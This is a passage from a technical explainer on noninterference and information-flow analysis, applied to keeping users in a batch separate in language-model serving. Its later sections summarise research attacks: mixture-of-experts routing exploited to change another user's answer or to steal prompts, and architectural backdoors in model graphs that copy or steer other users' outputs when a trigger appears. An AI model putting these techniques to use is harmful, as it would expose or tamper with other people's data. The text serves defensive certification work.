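If no path of data and control dependences leads from Ben's input to Ann's output, changing Ben's input cannot change Ann's output. The proof uses a slice, which is the set of all steps from which a path leads to a chosen step, here `out`. It has three parts:

1. Turn every step outside the slice into a step that does nothing. Ann's output stays the same. If a step in the slice used a value from outside it, a data arrow would have brought the outside step into the slice. If an outside condition decided whether a step in the slice ran, a control arrow would have done so.
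2. Run the reduced program twice, with the same request from Ann and different requests from Ben. No path leads from `in` to `out`, so Ben's input is outside the slice. The first step in the slice reads only constants or Ann's data and gives the same value in both runs. If the first k steps agree, the conditions among them agree too, so both runs reach the same next step. That step reads the same values and therefore produces the same result. By induction, all steps in the slice agree, and so does Ann's output.
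3. By part 1, the two original runs give Ann the same outputs as the two reduced runs, so they also agree with each other.

This is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Ann can't learn anything about Ben's request from the numbers she receives, and Ben can't tamper with Ann's answer. The first goal is confidentiality, which concerns where information goes, and the second is integrity, which concerns where it comes from. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the two as duals.

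### Where the proof can fail

The argument holds only if the list of what each step reads and writes is complete. If `p` and `q` are two names for the same array, `p[0] = x2; y1 = q[0]` gives Ben's number to Ann, but a graph built as if they were different arrays has no arrow between the two steps. The errors in LLVM's dependence analysis would have the same effect, since a missed collision leaves an arrow out of the graph.

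Calls to functions without source code raise the same problem. *Modular Information Flow through Ownership* (Crichton, Patrignani and colleagues, 2022) presents Flowistry, an analysis for Rust. Rust does not let a program change data through one name while other names can reach it, and its types show which data a function may change. Flowistry assumes that a function changes everything it is allowed to change, and that each change may depend on everything the function can read. In large Rust programs, this gave the same result as examining the called functions in 94% of cases. In the others, the sets of possible influences were on average 7% larger. Crichton and colleagues proved the method sound for a formal model of Rust.

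The graph must also include all state that the steps share. Suppose each call to a function `next()` adds 1 to a private counter, which starts at 0, and returns the new value. If Ben's request calls `next()` x₂ times and Ann's request then calls it once, Ann receives x₂ + 1. A graph that treats `next()` as a function without inputs shows no path from Ben's request to Ann's. Making the counter an explicit input and output of each call, as in `(y1, s2) = next(s1)`, reveals the path.

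The induction also assumes that each step is deterministic and that both runs execute the steps in the same order. Mantel and Sudbrock show what can go wrong when two threads share memory. In their example, with the variables renamed, the first thread takes one extra step if Ben's bit `x2` is true:

```
Thread 1: if (x2) { skip; skip } else { skip }; y1 = True
Thread 2: skip; skip; y1 = False
```

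Here `skip` is a step that does nothing. If the threads take turns and thread 1 goes first, thread 1's assignment comes last when `x2` is true, and thread 2's comes last when `x2` is false, so Ann's result `y1` is a copy of Ben's bit. Neither thread's graph has a path from `x2` to `y1`, because both threads assign constants and neither assignment is conditional. Mantel and Sudbrock point out that an earlier graph-based analysis for concurrent Java programs, which had no soundness proof, missed leaks of this kind. Their own analysis adds arrows to account for how other threads may read or write shared variables, and rejects a program if a condition that depends on secret data could affect the order of events.

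Finally, both runs must finish. In `while (x2 > 0) skip; y1 = 5`, Ann receives 5 if Ben's number is zero or negative, and nothing otherwise. There is no control arrow from the loop to the assignment, because every route to the program's end passes through the assignment. The theorem does not rule out this leak, because it covers only pairs of runs that finish. The leak can be larger if the program sends results as it runs. If it counts upwards, sends Ann each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches Ben's number, the last number Ann receives is Ben's.

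### Passing labels along

Instead of searching for paths, an analysis can attach a label to each value that records whose input may have influenced it. The labels for two people are ∅, {Ann}, {Ben} and {Ann, Ben}, and the analysis updates them as follows:

- A constant has the label ∅.
- The label of an expression is the union of the labels of its variables.
- An assignment gives the variable the expression's label, together with the labels of all conditions around the assignment.
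- After a branch, each variable has the union of the labels it would have after either side.

In the implicit flow above, `y1` has the label ∅ if the program skips the second assignment, and {Ben} if it doesn't. The union of the two labels is {Ben}, so the analysis detects the flow. The condition's label stops applying after the branch, because the program reaches the next line whichever way the branch goes.

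The analysis may need several passes over a loop. Suppose `y1`, `t` and `u` start as constants, and a loop repeats `y1 = t; t = u; u = x2`. After one pass, `u` has the label {Ben}. After two, `t` has it too, and after three, so does `y1`. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops. It always stops because labels only grow and there are finitely many of them.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) traces this approach to a 1977 paper by Dorothy and Peter Denning, who arranged security labels in a lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which any two elements have a smallest element above both, called their join, and a largest element below both. Sets of people, for example, are ordered by inclusion, and their join is their union. Phan describes the simplest security lattice, which has two labels, "low" for public data and "high" for secret data. Information may flow from low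 to high but not from high to low.

For many years, research on such analyses was largely separate from research on what security should mean. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Volpano, Smith and Irvine with being the first to connect the two explicitly. In 1996, the three expressed the Dennings' analysis as a security type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check just as it checks that a program doesn't add a number to a piece of text. They then proved that every program that passes the check is noninterferent.

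A simple type system gives each variable one label for the whole program, which causes false alarms when the program reuses a variable. In `t = x1; y1 = t; t = x2; y2 = t`, `t` must have the label {Ann, Ben}, so `y1` gets that label too. A flow-sensitive system lets the label of `t` change from {Ann} to {Ben} between the two uses, so `y1` gets only {Ann}.

Dependence graphs appealed to researchers partly because they seemed more precise than type systems. Mantel and Sudbrock compared a flow-sensitive type system by Hunt and Sands with a graph-based analysis by Wasserrab, Lohner and Snelting, on a small language with assignments, branches and loops. To their surprise, the two analyses accept exactly the same programs. The type system's final label for a variable is the join of the labels of all inputs that have a path to it in the graph. The choice between the two therefore depends on other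 advantages, such as a type system's ability to check parts of a program separately or a graph's ability to show the path that caused an alarm.

When a function has several callers, a naive search can find false dependences. Suppose Ann's and Ben's requests both use a function that swaps two numbers. The search can enter the function from Ben's call and leave it at the return to Ann's, although no run of the program does this. A context-sensitive analysis follows only paths on which each return goes back to the matching call. Hammer and Snelting argue in *Flow-Sensitive, Context-Sensitive, and Object-sensitive Information Flow Control Based on Program Dependence Graphs* that many analyses raise false alarms because they ignore the order of statements, the calling context or the difference between objects.

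### Proofs checked by machine

A mistake in the proof of an analysis could make all of its certificates unreliable. A proof assistant reduces this risk by checking every step of a proof mechanically. *Abstract Certification of Global Non-Interference in Rewriting Logic* (2010) credits Wasserrab and colleagues with the first machine-checked proof for information-flow control based on dependence graphs. That proof covered single procedures in deterministic programs that terminate.

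*Proving Information Flow Noninterference by Reusing a Machine-Checked Correctness Proof for Slicing* (Wasserrab and Lohner, 2010) extended the result to programs whose procedures call one another. The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, follows the argument above: slicing preserves the chosen outputs, so secret inputs outside the slice can't affect them. The general theory of slicing took 19,200 lines, and the proof of noninterference added 1,400.

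The theory is independent of any particular programming language. To apply it to a language, someone must define that language's graph and prove that the graph meets certain conditions, including that the recorded reads and writes match what each step does. Wasserrab and Lohner did this in 6,700 lines for a small language with procedures, and in 3,400 lines for Jinja bytecode, which models the machine-level code of a large part of Java. In the process, they found that they had forgotten a necessary condition. *HoRStify* (2023) reuses the general slicing theorem to analyse smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Applying the theorem to model graphs would require a similar proof for every operator.

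### Comparing two runs

Paths and labels both raise the earlier false alarm about `y1 = x1 + x2 - x2`, where Ben's whole number always cancels.

Self-composition, which takes its name from work by Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, turns the definition of noninterference into a claim about a single larger program. This program contains two copies of the original with separate variables. Ann's input is the same in both copies, but Ben's may differ:

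```
y1  = x1 + x2  - x2
y1' = x1 + x2' - x2'
assert y1 == y1'
```

If the assertion holds for all values of `x1`, `x2` and `x2'`, Ben has no influence on Ann's result. Algebra proves it here, because both sides equal `x1`. The program that divides by the sum does let Ben influence Ann's result, because the assertion fails when Ann's number is 1 and Ben's is 3 in one copy and 1 in the other.

Wasserrab and Lohner describe how Darvas, Hähnle and Sands used a theorem prover to verify programs that slicing rejects. One is `l = h; l = l - h`, which always leaves the public variable `l` at zero. Another is `if (false) l = h`, in which the assignment never runs. The examples were very small, and Wasserrab and Lohner say it is unclear whether the approach scales to programs with many variables.

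Branches are part of the difficulty. A program with ten independent branches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, but two copies have 1,048,576 pairs of routes. Loops can be even harder. Suppose a loop runs `s = g(s, x1)` a million times and then gives `s` to Ann. If the first copy finishes before the second begins, a verifier must describe `s` exactly after a million steps to compare the results. If the copies advance together, the verifier only has to show that equal values of `s` stay equal after one more step. This is simple only if both loops run the same number of times, and that number may depend on Ben's input.

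Label propagation is enough to show that `x2` has no influence in this example, because `x2` doesn't appear in it. An analyst can therefore use labels for most of a program and compare two runs only where a label indicates possible influence.

### Why no analysis can be exact

Because of the halting problem, every sound analysis must reject some noninterferent programs. Banning loops isn't enough to avoid this. Suppose Ann supplies three positive whole numbers `a`, `b` and `c`, and the program computes:

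```
y1 = 0
if (a*a*a + b*b*b == c*c*c)
    y1 = x2
```

Ben's number never reaches Ann, because the sum of two positive cubes is never a cube. To accept this program, an analysis would have to prove a case of Fermat's last theorem. A similar program could use any polynomial equation in whole numbers as its condition. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. So no algorithm can decide, for every program of this form, whether Ben influences Ann. Self-composition has the same limit, because a verifier may never prove or refute the assertion.

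On a real machine, wrap-around can change the answer. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, 2048³ = 2³³ wraps around to 0. If Ann chooses 2048 for all three numbers, the condition becomes 0 + 0 = 0, so she receives Ben's number.

### When outputs are random

For a randomised program, noninterference compares distributions of outputs instead of single outputs. If r stands for all the random numbers that the program draws, the condition is

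P(f₁(x₁, x₂, r) = y) = P(f₁(x₁, x₂′, r) = y)

for every output y and all x₁, x₂ and x₂′.

A weaker condition, which Sabelfeld and Myers describe as possibilistic security, requires only that the set of possible outputs stay the same. Suppose Ben's input is a bit, and Ann receives that bit with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1. Both outputs are possible whatever Ben sends, so the program passes the weaker test. But Ann can guess Ben's bit correctly 90% of the time, so the program fails the probabilistic test.

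The path argument still works if we treat the random numbers, r, as an extra input whose distribution doesn't depend on anyone's request. If no path leads from Ben's input to Ann's output, changing his input doesn't change her output for any fixed r, so it doesn't change the output's distribution either. But an unchanged distribution doesn't prove that there is no path. In the earlier example where Ann learns only whether two coin flips differ, suppose the program draws one flip, r, and Ben supplies the other. Changing Ben's bit then changes her output for any fixed r but leaves its distribution the same.

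This program is safe only if r stays hidden from Ann. If she also receives r, she can work out Ben's bit, even though each of her two outputs is still a fair coin flip on its own. The test must therefore compare the joint distribution of everything she sees. *A Theory of Slicing for Probabilistic Control-Flow Graphs* (2017) uses a similar idea to prove slicing correct for probabilistic programs. The proof follows two groups of variables and shows that if they start out independent, they remain so at each step, where independence means that the probability of any combined state is the product of the separate probabilities.

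When two requests share a random number generator, one can change the other's output without changing the distribution of that output. Suppose Ben's request uses some of the generator's numbers before Ann's request takes the next one. If the numbers are truly random and independent, the distribution of Ann's output doesn't depend on how many Ben's request used. But most software generators compute their numbers from a starting value called a seed. For a fixed seed, Ben's request changes which number Ann's request gets, and so can change her output.

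### Why model graphs are easier to analyse

Most model graphs avoid the features that make ordinary programs difficult to analyze. Each operator produces new tensors instead of overwriting old ones, so a name always refers to the same value and the analysis doesn't need to track the order of statements. There are no pointers, so two names can't refer to the same memory. If the graph also has no loops, label propagation needs only one pass, from inputs to outputs, and every run finishes.

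Fixed control flow also removes implicit flows. Where an ordinary program would branch, a model graph often computes both alternatives and selects one with an operator. For example, `where(x2 > 0, p, q)` returns `p` if the condition is true and `q` otherwise. The condition is one of the operator's inputs, so Ben's influence appears as an ordinary data dependence. However, ONNX also has operators for branches and loops, and graphs that use them need the rules for control dependence.

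The operators come from a fixed list with published definitions, so an analyst can work out once what each reads and writes. The analysis has to track rows or single elements separately, because Ann's and Ben's rows are usually in the same tensor. A graph with one node per tensor would therefore have a path from Ben's input to Ann's output through the first operator.

Known shapes make this possible. When the analysis knows the size of every tensor, it knows which elements exist, and positions such as 4r + c remain linear, so the dependence tests for arrays apply. Consider a matrix product with fixed weights:

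y[b][k] = Σ_c x[b][c] · W[c][k].

Row b of the output is computed from only row b of `x`, so no arrow leads from Ben's row to Ann's. In the sum m = Σ_b x[b], an arrow leads from every row to m, so any operator that later combines m with Ann's row completes a path from Ben's row to Ann's.

In some operators, positions or shapes still depend on the data. ONNX's `NonZero` lists the positions of all non-zero elements in a tensor, row by row. If Ben's row comes first, the number of non-zero elements in it determines where Ann's entries begin in the list. An analysis that can't bound such an effect has to assume that every row of the input may influence every element of the output.

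## Where do ordinary models let one batch entry influence another?

Most operators in a network process each row of a batch separately. The exceptions usually exist for benign reasons, such as making training more stable or using the hardware more fully. They either combine numbers from several rows or make rows share a limited resource, and in both cases one row's input can affect another row's output.

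### Batch normalisation

Networks train more easily when the numbers passing through them stay within a similar range. Batch normalisation keeps them there by rescaling each column of the table:

y[b] = γ · (x[b] − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the column's mean and variance over the batch, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights. The mean and variance are reductions over all rows, so every row can influence every output.

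Suppose γ is 1, β is 0 and ε is small enough to ignore. If Ann's number is 1 and Ben's is 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so Ann's output is −1. If Ben's number is −1 instead, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is still 1, so Ann's output is 1. In a batch of two, Ann's output depends only on whose number is larger.

This happens in training mode. A finished network must also work on a single request, so in inference mode the layer uses fixed estimates of μ and σ² from training. It then only multiplies Ann's number by one constant and adds another, so Ben's row has no effect on her result. The `training_mode` attribute of ONNX's `BatchNormalization` operator selects between the two behaviours, so an analysis has to read it before propagating labels. A programmer who forgets to switch a model from training to evaluation mode before deploying it also lets batch entries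 influence each other.

Most large language models normalise the numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so this step does not let one batch entry influence another.

### Why private training rules it out

Influence between batch entries also matters during training. Suppose a hospital trains a network on patients' records and promises each patient that the result would be almost the same without their record. Differential privacy makes this promise precise by requiring that removing one record change the probability of any outcome of training by no more than a fixed factor, plus a tiny allowance.

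The usual method processes each batch as follows:

1. For each record, compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that record changes with each weight.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to adjust the weights.

When the other gradients stay the same, removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide that change. With batch normalisation, the other gradients change too, because the removed record contributed to the mean and variance used to compute them. Each can change by as much as 2C, since its length is at most C both before and after the removal. In a batch of 32, the sum could therefore change by as much as 31 × 2C + C = 63C, and noise chosen for a change of C is too small to support the privacy guarantee.

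Opacus, an open-source library for private training in PyTorch, checks for layers that let one batch entry influence another before training starts. Its `ModuleValidator` looks up the type of each layer in the model and reports an error for batch normalisation. It can also replace such layers with group normalisation, which computes its means and variances within a single batch entry. This check is much simpler than tracking labels through a graph, but because it goes by layer type, it wouldn't recognise a hand-written function that subtracts the batch mean.

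### One scale for the whole tensor

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit format has 256 values, so it can represent numbers from 0 to a maximum m in steps of m/255. To store a number, the program divides it by the step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. Multiplying the result by the step size later gives an approximation of the original number.

Dynamic quantisation chooses the grid while the network runs. ONNX's `DynamicQuantizeLinear` operator finds the smallest and largest numbers in the whole tensor and fits one grid to that range. If the tensor contains a batch, Ben's numbers can change the grid that Ann's numbers use:

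| Largest number in the batch | Step size | Ann's 1.0 is stored as | and comes back as | Ann's 0.15 is stored as | and comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 255 | 1.00 | 38 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.392 | 3 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann could see these numbers directly, she could also use the error to narrow down the maximum. From the value 1.18 (more exactly, 1.17647), she could work out that the maximum was 100, 150 or 300. If she had also sent a 5, it would come back as about 5.10 if the maximum was 100, and as about 4.71 if it was 150 or 300.

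Ben affects the grid only if one of his numbers sets the top or bottom of the range, so a few test runs may miss his influence. Label propagation finds it because the maximum is computed from every row.

Batch entries cannot influence each other through the grid if it is fixed before the network goes into service, or if each token has its own. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that standard practice in low-precision training is to use one scale for a whole tensor. A single unusually large number can then make all the others much less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 instead gives every group of 128 numbers within a token its own scale. The developers did this for accuracy, but it also means that no two requests share a scale. The report also discusses scaling these numbers in blocks of 128 by 128, each spanning 128 tokens,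 possibly from several texts, but this made training unstable.

Some systems estimate the current scale from the largest values in earlier passes. If a server did this while answering requests, it would remove the path between Ann and Ben within a batch but create a path from earlier users to later users.

### Competition for experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. A router scores every expert for each token. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the k experts with the highest scores for that token. These scores depend only on the token's own activations, so this rule alone doesn't let one request influence another.

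The mixing starts when each expert has a limited number of places. If most tokens go to the same expert, the hardware running the others stands idle, so designers often set a capacity limit. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula:

capacity = round(k · C · B · T / n),

where B is the number of requests, T the number of tokens in each, n the number of experts and C a factor that leaves some slack. With two requests of two tokens each, two experts, k = 1 and C = 1, each expert has two places.

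In first-come routing, the program assigns tokens to experts in batch order. Suppose Ben's tokens b₁ and b₂ come before Ann's tokens a₁ and a₂, and all four score highest for expert 1. Ben's tokens fill the expert's two places, so Ann's tokens pass to the next layer without an expert's contribution. (Some systems send such tokens to another expert instead.) If Ben sends a different request whose tokens score highest for expert 2, expert 1 processes both of Ann's tokens. Ann's output can therefore change when Ben's request changes, even if hers stays the same.

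If Ann comes first in the batch and k = 1, Ben can't take her places, so influence runs only from Ann to Ben. When k = 2, Ben can take them, because the usual procedure assigns every token's first choice before any second choice, as Hayes and colleagues explain. If both of Ben's tokens have expert 2 as their first choice, they fill it before the program reaches a₁'s second choice.

Expert-choice routing works the other way round: each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it, up to its capacity. Here each expert again has two places, and Ben changes only b₁:

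| Token | Scores for experts 1 and 2 | Assigned to | Scores after Ben's change | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 2 |
| b₁ | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 |
| b₂ | 0.2, 0.8 | 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2 |

Ben's new token pushes a₂ out of expert 1, although a₂'s scores have not changed. With more experts, several may pick the same token while another token gets no expert. Position in the batch now matters only when two tokens have the same score.

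### Two demonstrations from 2024

Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this competition could change an answer. They used Mixtral-8×7B, an openly available language model with eight experts per layer. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they added one. The batch had eight requests of 12 tokens each, 96 in total, and each expert had room for 38 tokens. One request was for the sum of 1 and 1, and the researchers controlled the other seven and the order of the batch.

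At first, the model's most likely next token for the target request was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. The researchers then searched for text to use in the other seven requests that would change this prediction, and found text that made "1" the most likely token. The change began when one expert no longer had room for one of the target request's tokens, which also altered the routing in later layers.

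The search succeeded when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, and failed at 50% or more. It also failed when the target request came first. Only a capacity as large as the whole batch rules out the influence, because then no token can lose its place. Hayes and colleagues also suggest shuffling the batch and choosing experts partly at random, but note that these measures give no guarantee.

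*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same kind of competition can reveal what another user wrote. The researchers took the first two layers of Mixtral and replaced the routing with expert choice across the batch. When two identical tokens compete for an expert's last place, their order in the batch decides which one gets it, so the outcome can show whether a guess matches someone else's text. The researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full.

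The experiment proves that one batch entry can influence another, though the conditions were favourable. Yona and colleagues had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could submit the secret word with their own requests as often as they liked. They considered only lowercase letters and spaces as guesses, and rounded some numbers to make ties more likely. The computation also grew exponentially with the number of layers and experts, and they judged the method infeasible against real systems at the time.

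The leak that Yona and colleagues call a side channel passes through computed values, so a proof about the model graph has to cover it. Their claim that one user's data can hardly affect another's output in a model without experts isn't true if the model uses whole-tensor quantisation.

### When later words influence earlier ones

Expert choice can also let a later token influence an earlier one in the same text. A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, and during training it processes all positions in one pass. Suppose the text is "the bank was steep", and an expert takes two of the four tokens. If "steep" has a high score, the expert can take it instead of "bank". The network's output at "bank", which it uses to predict "was", then depends on a later word.

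Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the choice of tokens could carry. Suppose there are N experts and each token gets K of them on average. Each expert then takes a fraction R = K/N of the tokens. Counting the possible selections shows that one layer can carry more than

K · log₂((1 − R)/R)

bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, R is 1/8, and the formula gives 2 · log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, whereas 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

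This is the most that could leak, and a trained network may use less. To test whether training exploits the leak, Wang and colleagues trained a model with two billion weights and varied the group of tokens from which experts choose. With groups of 512 tokens, a quarter of a text, the prediction error fell by about 10%, which is abnormally large. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens across groups, so that a token's neighbours were usually in other groups. The network had apparently learned to use hints about the next token. This doesn't help it write new text, because the next token doesn't exist yet.

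Keeping users apart and keeping later tokens from influencing earlier ones are separate requirements. If experts choose only among the tokens of one text, Ann and Ben stay separate, but Ann's later words can affect how the model processes her earlier ones. If a server adds one token to each request at a time and experts choose among these newest tokens, no later words are involved, but Ann's and Ben's tokens compete for places in the same experts.

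A stored threshold can meet both requirements. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) send a token to an expert whenever its score exceeds a number c. During training, c is a running average of the lowest score that would have won a place at the expert. After training, c is fixed, so each decision depends only on the token's own score. In a model with 2.4 billion weights, this method reached a prediction error of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for token choice and 2.621 for expert choice over 256,000 tokens. But Sun and colleagues added a capacity limit in their experiments to avoid running out of memory. If a server kept such a limit and an expert reached it, tokens would again compete for its places.

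### Do current models still route this way?

Most published language models now use token choice without dropping tokens. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes choosing the top k experts for each token as the de facto strategy. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) lists token choice and "dropless" kernels, which handle any number of tokens per expert, among the most common features of large models in 2026. Li wrote this survey with the help of an AI tool, but developers' reports are consistent with it.

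The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with no capacity limit. Its developers found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5. Early in training, each step took about 15% longer without a limit than with a factor of 1.5, but the gap shrank as the router learned to spread tokens more evenly.

DeepSeek-V3 also drops no tokens in training or in use. Its technical report attributes this to balanced loads, which the developers achieve in service partly by running extra copies of busy experts. A copy has the same weights as the original, so using it changes where a computation runs but not its formula. But a record of never dropping tokens is weaker evidence for a proof than code that sets no limit on tokens per expert, because an unusual batch might still overload an expert. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the same expert design with minor changes.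 In its first few layers, a fixed function of the token's identity selects the experts, so other requests cannot affect the choice.

Expert choice is still used in models where word order is less of an obstacle. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that revise many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. In the first layer, 20–32% of tokens got no expert from the router, though the experts shared by all tokens still processed them. Whether such a model lets one user's text influence another's depends on whether its experts choose tokens within one text or across the batch.

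A server can also add an expert-capacity limit to a model that never had one. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes this because the busiest expert delays all the others. In its tests, dropping 12% of overloaded tokens raised the speed of a version of Mixtral by 85%. So although the usual published designs don't let batch entries influence each other through expert capacity, a server running them may still allow it. Li's comparison covers models with published designs, so it doesn't show what other companies do.

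### Mathematics or implementation?

With batch normalisation in training mode or expert choice across a batch, the formula for one entry's output includes other entries' inputs. The entries would therefore influence each other even on a computer with unlimited memory and perfect precision. Preventing this means changing the formula, which doesn't always require new training. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained with expert choice over large batches can use stored thresholds afterwards.

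Whole-tensor quantisation usually comes from the implementation, which makes rows share a scale even though the original formula may keep them separate. Rounding differences that depend on the batch also come from the implementation. By contrast, the backdoors that Küchler and colleagues study are paths between batch entries that someone deliberately adds to the model graph.

Developers can train a model with a capacity limit, which makes the limit part of the function the model learns to compute. A server's operator can also add the limit later without changing the weights, as Hayes and colleagues did to Mixtral. This gives batch entries a way to influence one another that the original model didn't have. An analyst must therefore examine the version that will run. A proof about Mixtral's original graph doesn't cover a server that drops tokens, and a proof about an unquantised network doesn't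 cover the version with `DynamicQuantizeLinear`.

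## How can a model be certified to keep the users in a batch apart?

The Batch Isolation Checker reads an ONNX graph and tries to prove that no user's input can affect another user's output. Küchler and colleagues wrote it as a defence against attackers who tamper with a model's graph, and tried it on 1,680 published model files. It gives each user in the batch a separate label and passes the labels from operator to operator, as an analysis of an ordinary program passes them from line to line.

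### Tampering with the graph

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a system and can switch on later. Attackers usually plant backdoors in a neural network's weights by slipping altered examples into the training data. The trained network then misclassifies any input that contains a chosen pattern. An architectural backdoor instead changes the network's graph. According to Küchler and colleagues, the first one, from 2023, made small vision networks react to a checkerboard pattern.

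These earlier backdoors mostly changed the answer to the attacker's own request, so it was unclear how much harm they could do. Batching lets a backdoor reach other people's requests. Küchler and colleagues showed that a handful of extra operators can copy data from one batch entry to another when a request contains a secret trigger. An attacker can then receive the answer meant for someone else, or replace it. The attacker can also steer that answer, for example towards a refusal. Copying works every time the trigger is present, but the success rate of steering ranged from 3% to 100% in tests on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, depending on the goal and the variant.

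The attacker could be anyone who can change the model before it is deployed, such as an employee, the hosting company or a stranger who uploads models to a public website. Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. Earlier researchers asked language models to look for architectural backdoors, but such a search can't guarantee that a model has none.

Ben's data can reach Ann's output only through operators in the graph. Label propagation follows every such path, whether or not any known request activates it, so nobody has to guess the trigger.

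### One label for each user

The checker gives every tensor a shadow tensor of the same shape. Where the data tensor holds a number, the shadow tensor holds a label showing whose input may have influenced that number. The check has three stages:

1. The checker fills the shadow tensors of the inputs with each user's label, according to their place in the batch. Weights and other constants get a neutral label. It also records the label that each element of the output should have.
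2. It goes through the graph and works out the labels of each operator's outputs from the labels of its inputs.
3. It compares the labels that arrive at the outputs with the expected ones. If an element of Ann's output carries anyone else's label, the checker flags the model as potentially unsafe.

Each operator needs a propagation rule, but the rules are usually much simpler than the arithmetic, and many operators can share one:

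- An operator that changes each number separately, such as a sine, copies the labels.
- An operator that works on two tensors element by element, such as addition, combines the two labels at each position.
- A matrix product or a maximum combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each output element.
- An operator that only rearranges a tensor rearranges its shadow tensor in the same way.
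- Operators that select positions, such as `Gather` and `Scatter`, need rules of their own.

The path argument for ordinary programs also applies to these rules, as long as each rule combines the labels of all the elements that can affect an output element. If the label of an element in Ann's output doesn't include Ben, changing Ben's request can't change that element.

The proof covers one pass, but a chatbot needs many passes to write an answer. If the notes it keeps about Ann's conversation have only her label at the end of each pass, they can start the next pass with that label, so the result extends to the whole conversation. This requires the server to return everyone's notes to the right place in the batch, which Küchler and colleagues assume.

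### Two numbers in place of a set

An ordinary leak detector often needs only two labels, "sensitive" and "not sensitive", but a batch needs a label for each user, and any combination of users may influence a number. Recording that combination takes one bit per user, so a batch of 1,000 would need 1,000 bits for each number, which itself usually takes between 8 and 32 bits.

Küchler and colleagues avoid this by numbering the users and keeping only the smallest and largest number in each set. A set has exactly one member when its smallest and largest members are the same. For 1,000 users, each number fits in 10 bits, so the pair needs 20.

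The complete label has three parts: a set of flags F, the smallest user number a and the largest user number b. To combine two labels, the checker takes the union of the flags, the minimum of the smallest numbers and the maximum of the largest:

(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d)).

The neutral label is (∅, +∞, −∞). Combining it with another label changes nothing, because min(+∞, c) = c and max(−∞, d) = d. So when the network multiplies Ann's number by a weight, the result has only Ann's label. Since the order and grouping of the labels don't matter, a rule can combine thousands of them in whatever way is fastest. A set with an operation where grouping doesn't matter and one element changes nothing is called a monoid.

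The checker has to distinguish four cases:

| What can influence the value | Label |
|---|---|
| No user, and the value is fixed | (∅, +∞, −∞) |
| No user, but the value is random | ({random}, +∞, −∞) |
| One user, such as number 2 | (F, 2, 2) |
| Several users | (F, a, b) with a < b |

Once a label shows several users, no later step can turn it back into a label for one. Combining it with another label can lower a or leave it alone, and can raise b or leave it alone. If a was less than b before the step, it still is afterwards. A backdoor therefore can't hide Ben's data by passing it through a long series of further operators. (The published definition sorts labels into neutral, single and mixed, which leaves out random values that depend on no user. The slip doesn't affect this argument.)

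The shortcut loses information. If Ann is user 1, Ben user 2 and Cem user 3, the sets {Ann, Cem} and {Ann, Ben, Cem} both become (∅, 1, 3). This makes no difference for strangers in a batch, because either set means the value isn't one person's alone. It would matter if Ann were allowed to see Cem's data but not Ben's, because the label doesn't show whether Ben is included.

### A two-user graph by hand

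Suppose user 1, Ann, has the row (1, −2) and user 2, Ben, has the row (3, 4). The first operator replaces negative numbers with zero. The second multiplies each row by the weight matrix from the first example, which turns (a, b) into (2a + b, b). Below, ⟨1, 1⟩ means that the smallest and largest user numbers are both 1, with no flags.

| Step | Ann's row | Label of each element | Ben's row | Label of each element |
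|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −2) | ⟨1, 1⟩ | (3, 4) | ⟨2, 2⟩ |
| Negatives become zero | (1, 0) | ⟨1, 1⟩ | (3, 4) | ⟨2, 2⟩ |
| Matrix product | (2, 0) | ⟨1, 1⟩ | (10, 4) | ⟨2, 2⟩ |

The first step works on each number separately, so it copies the labels. In the matrix product, Ann's first output is 2·1 + 1·0. Its label combines the labels of Ann's two numbers with those of two weights. The weights are neutral, so that label is ⟨1, 1⟩. If the graph ended here, the checker would certify it for a batch of two.

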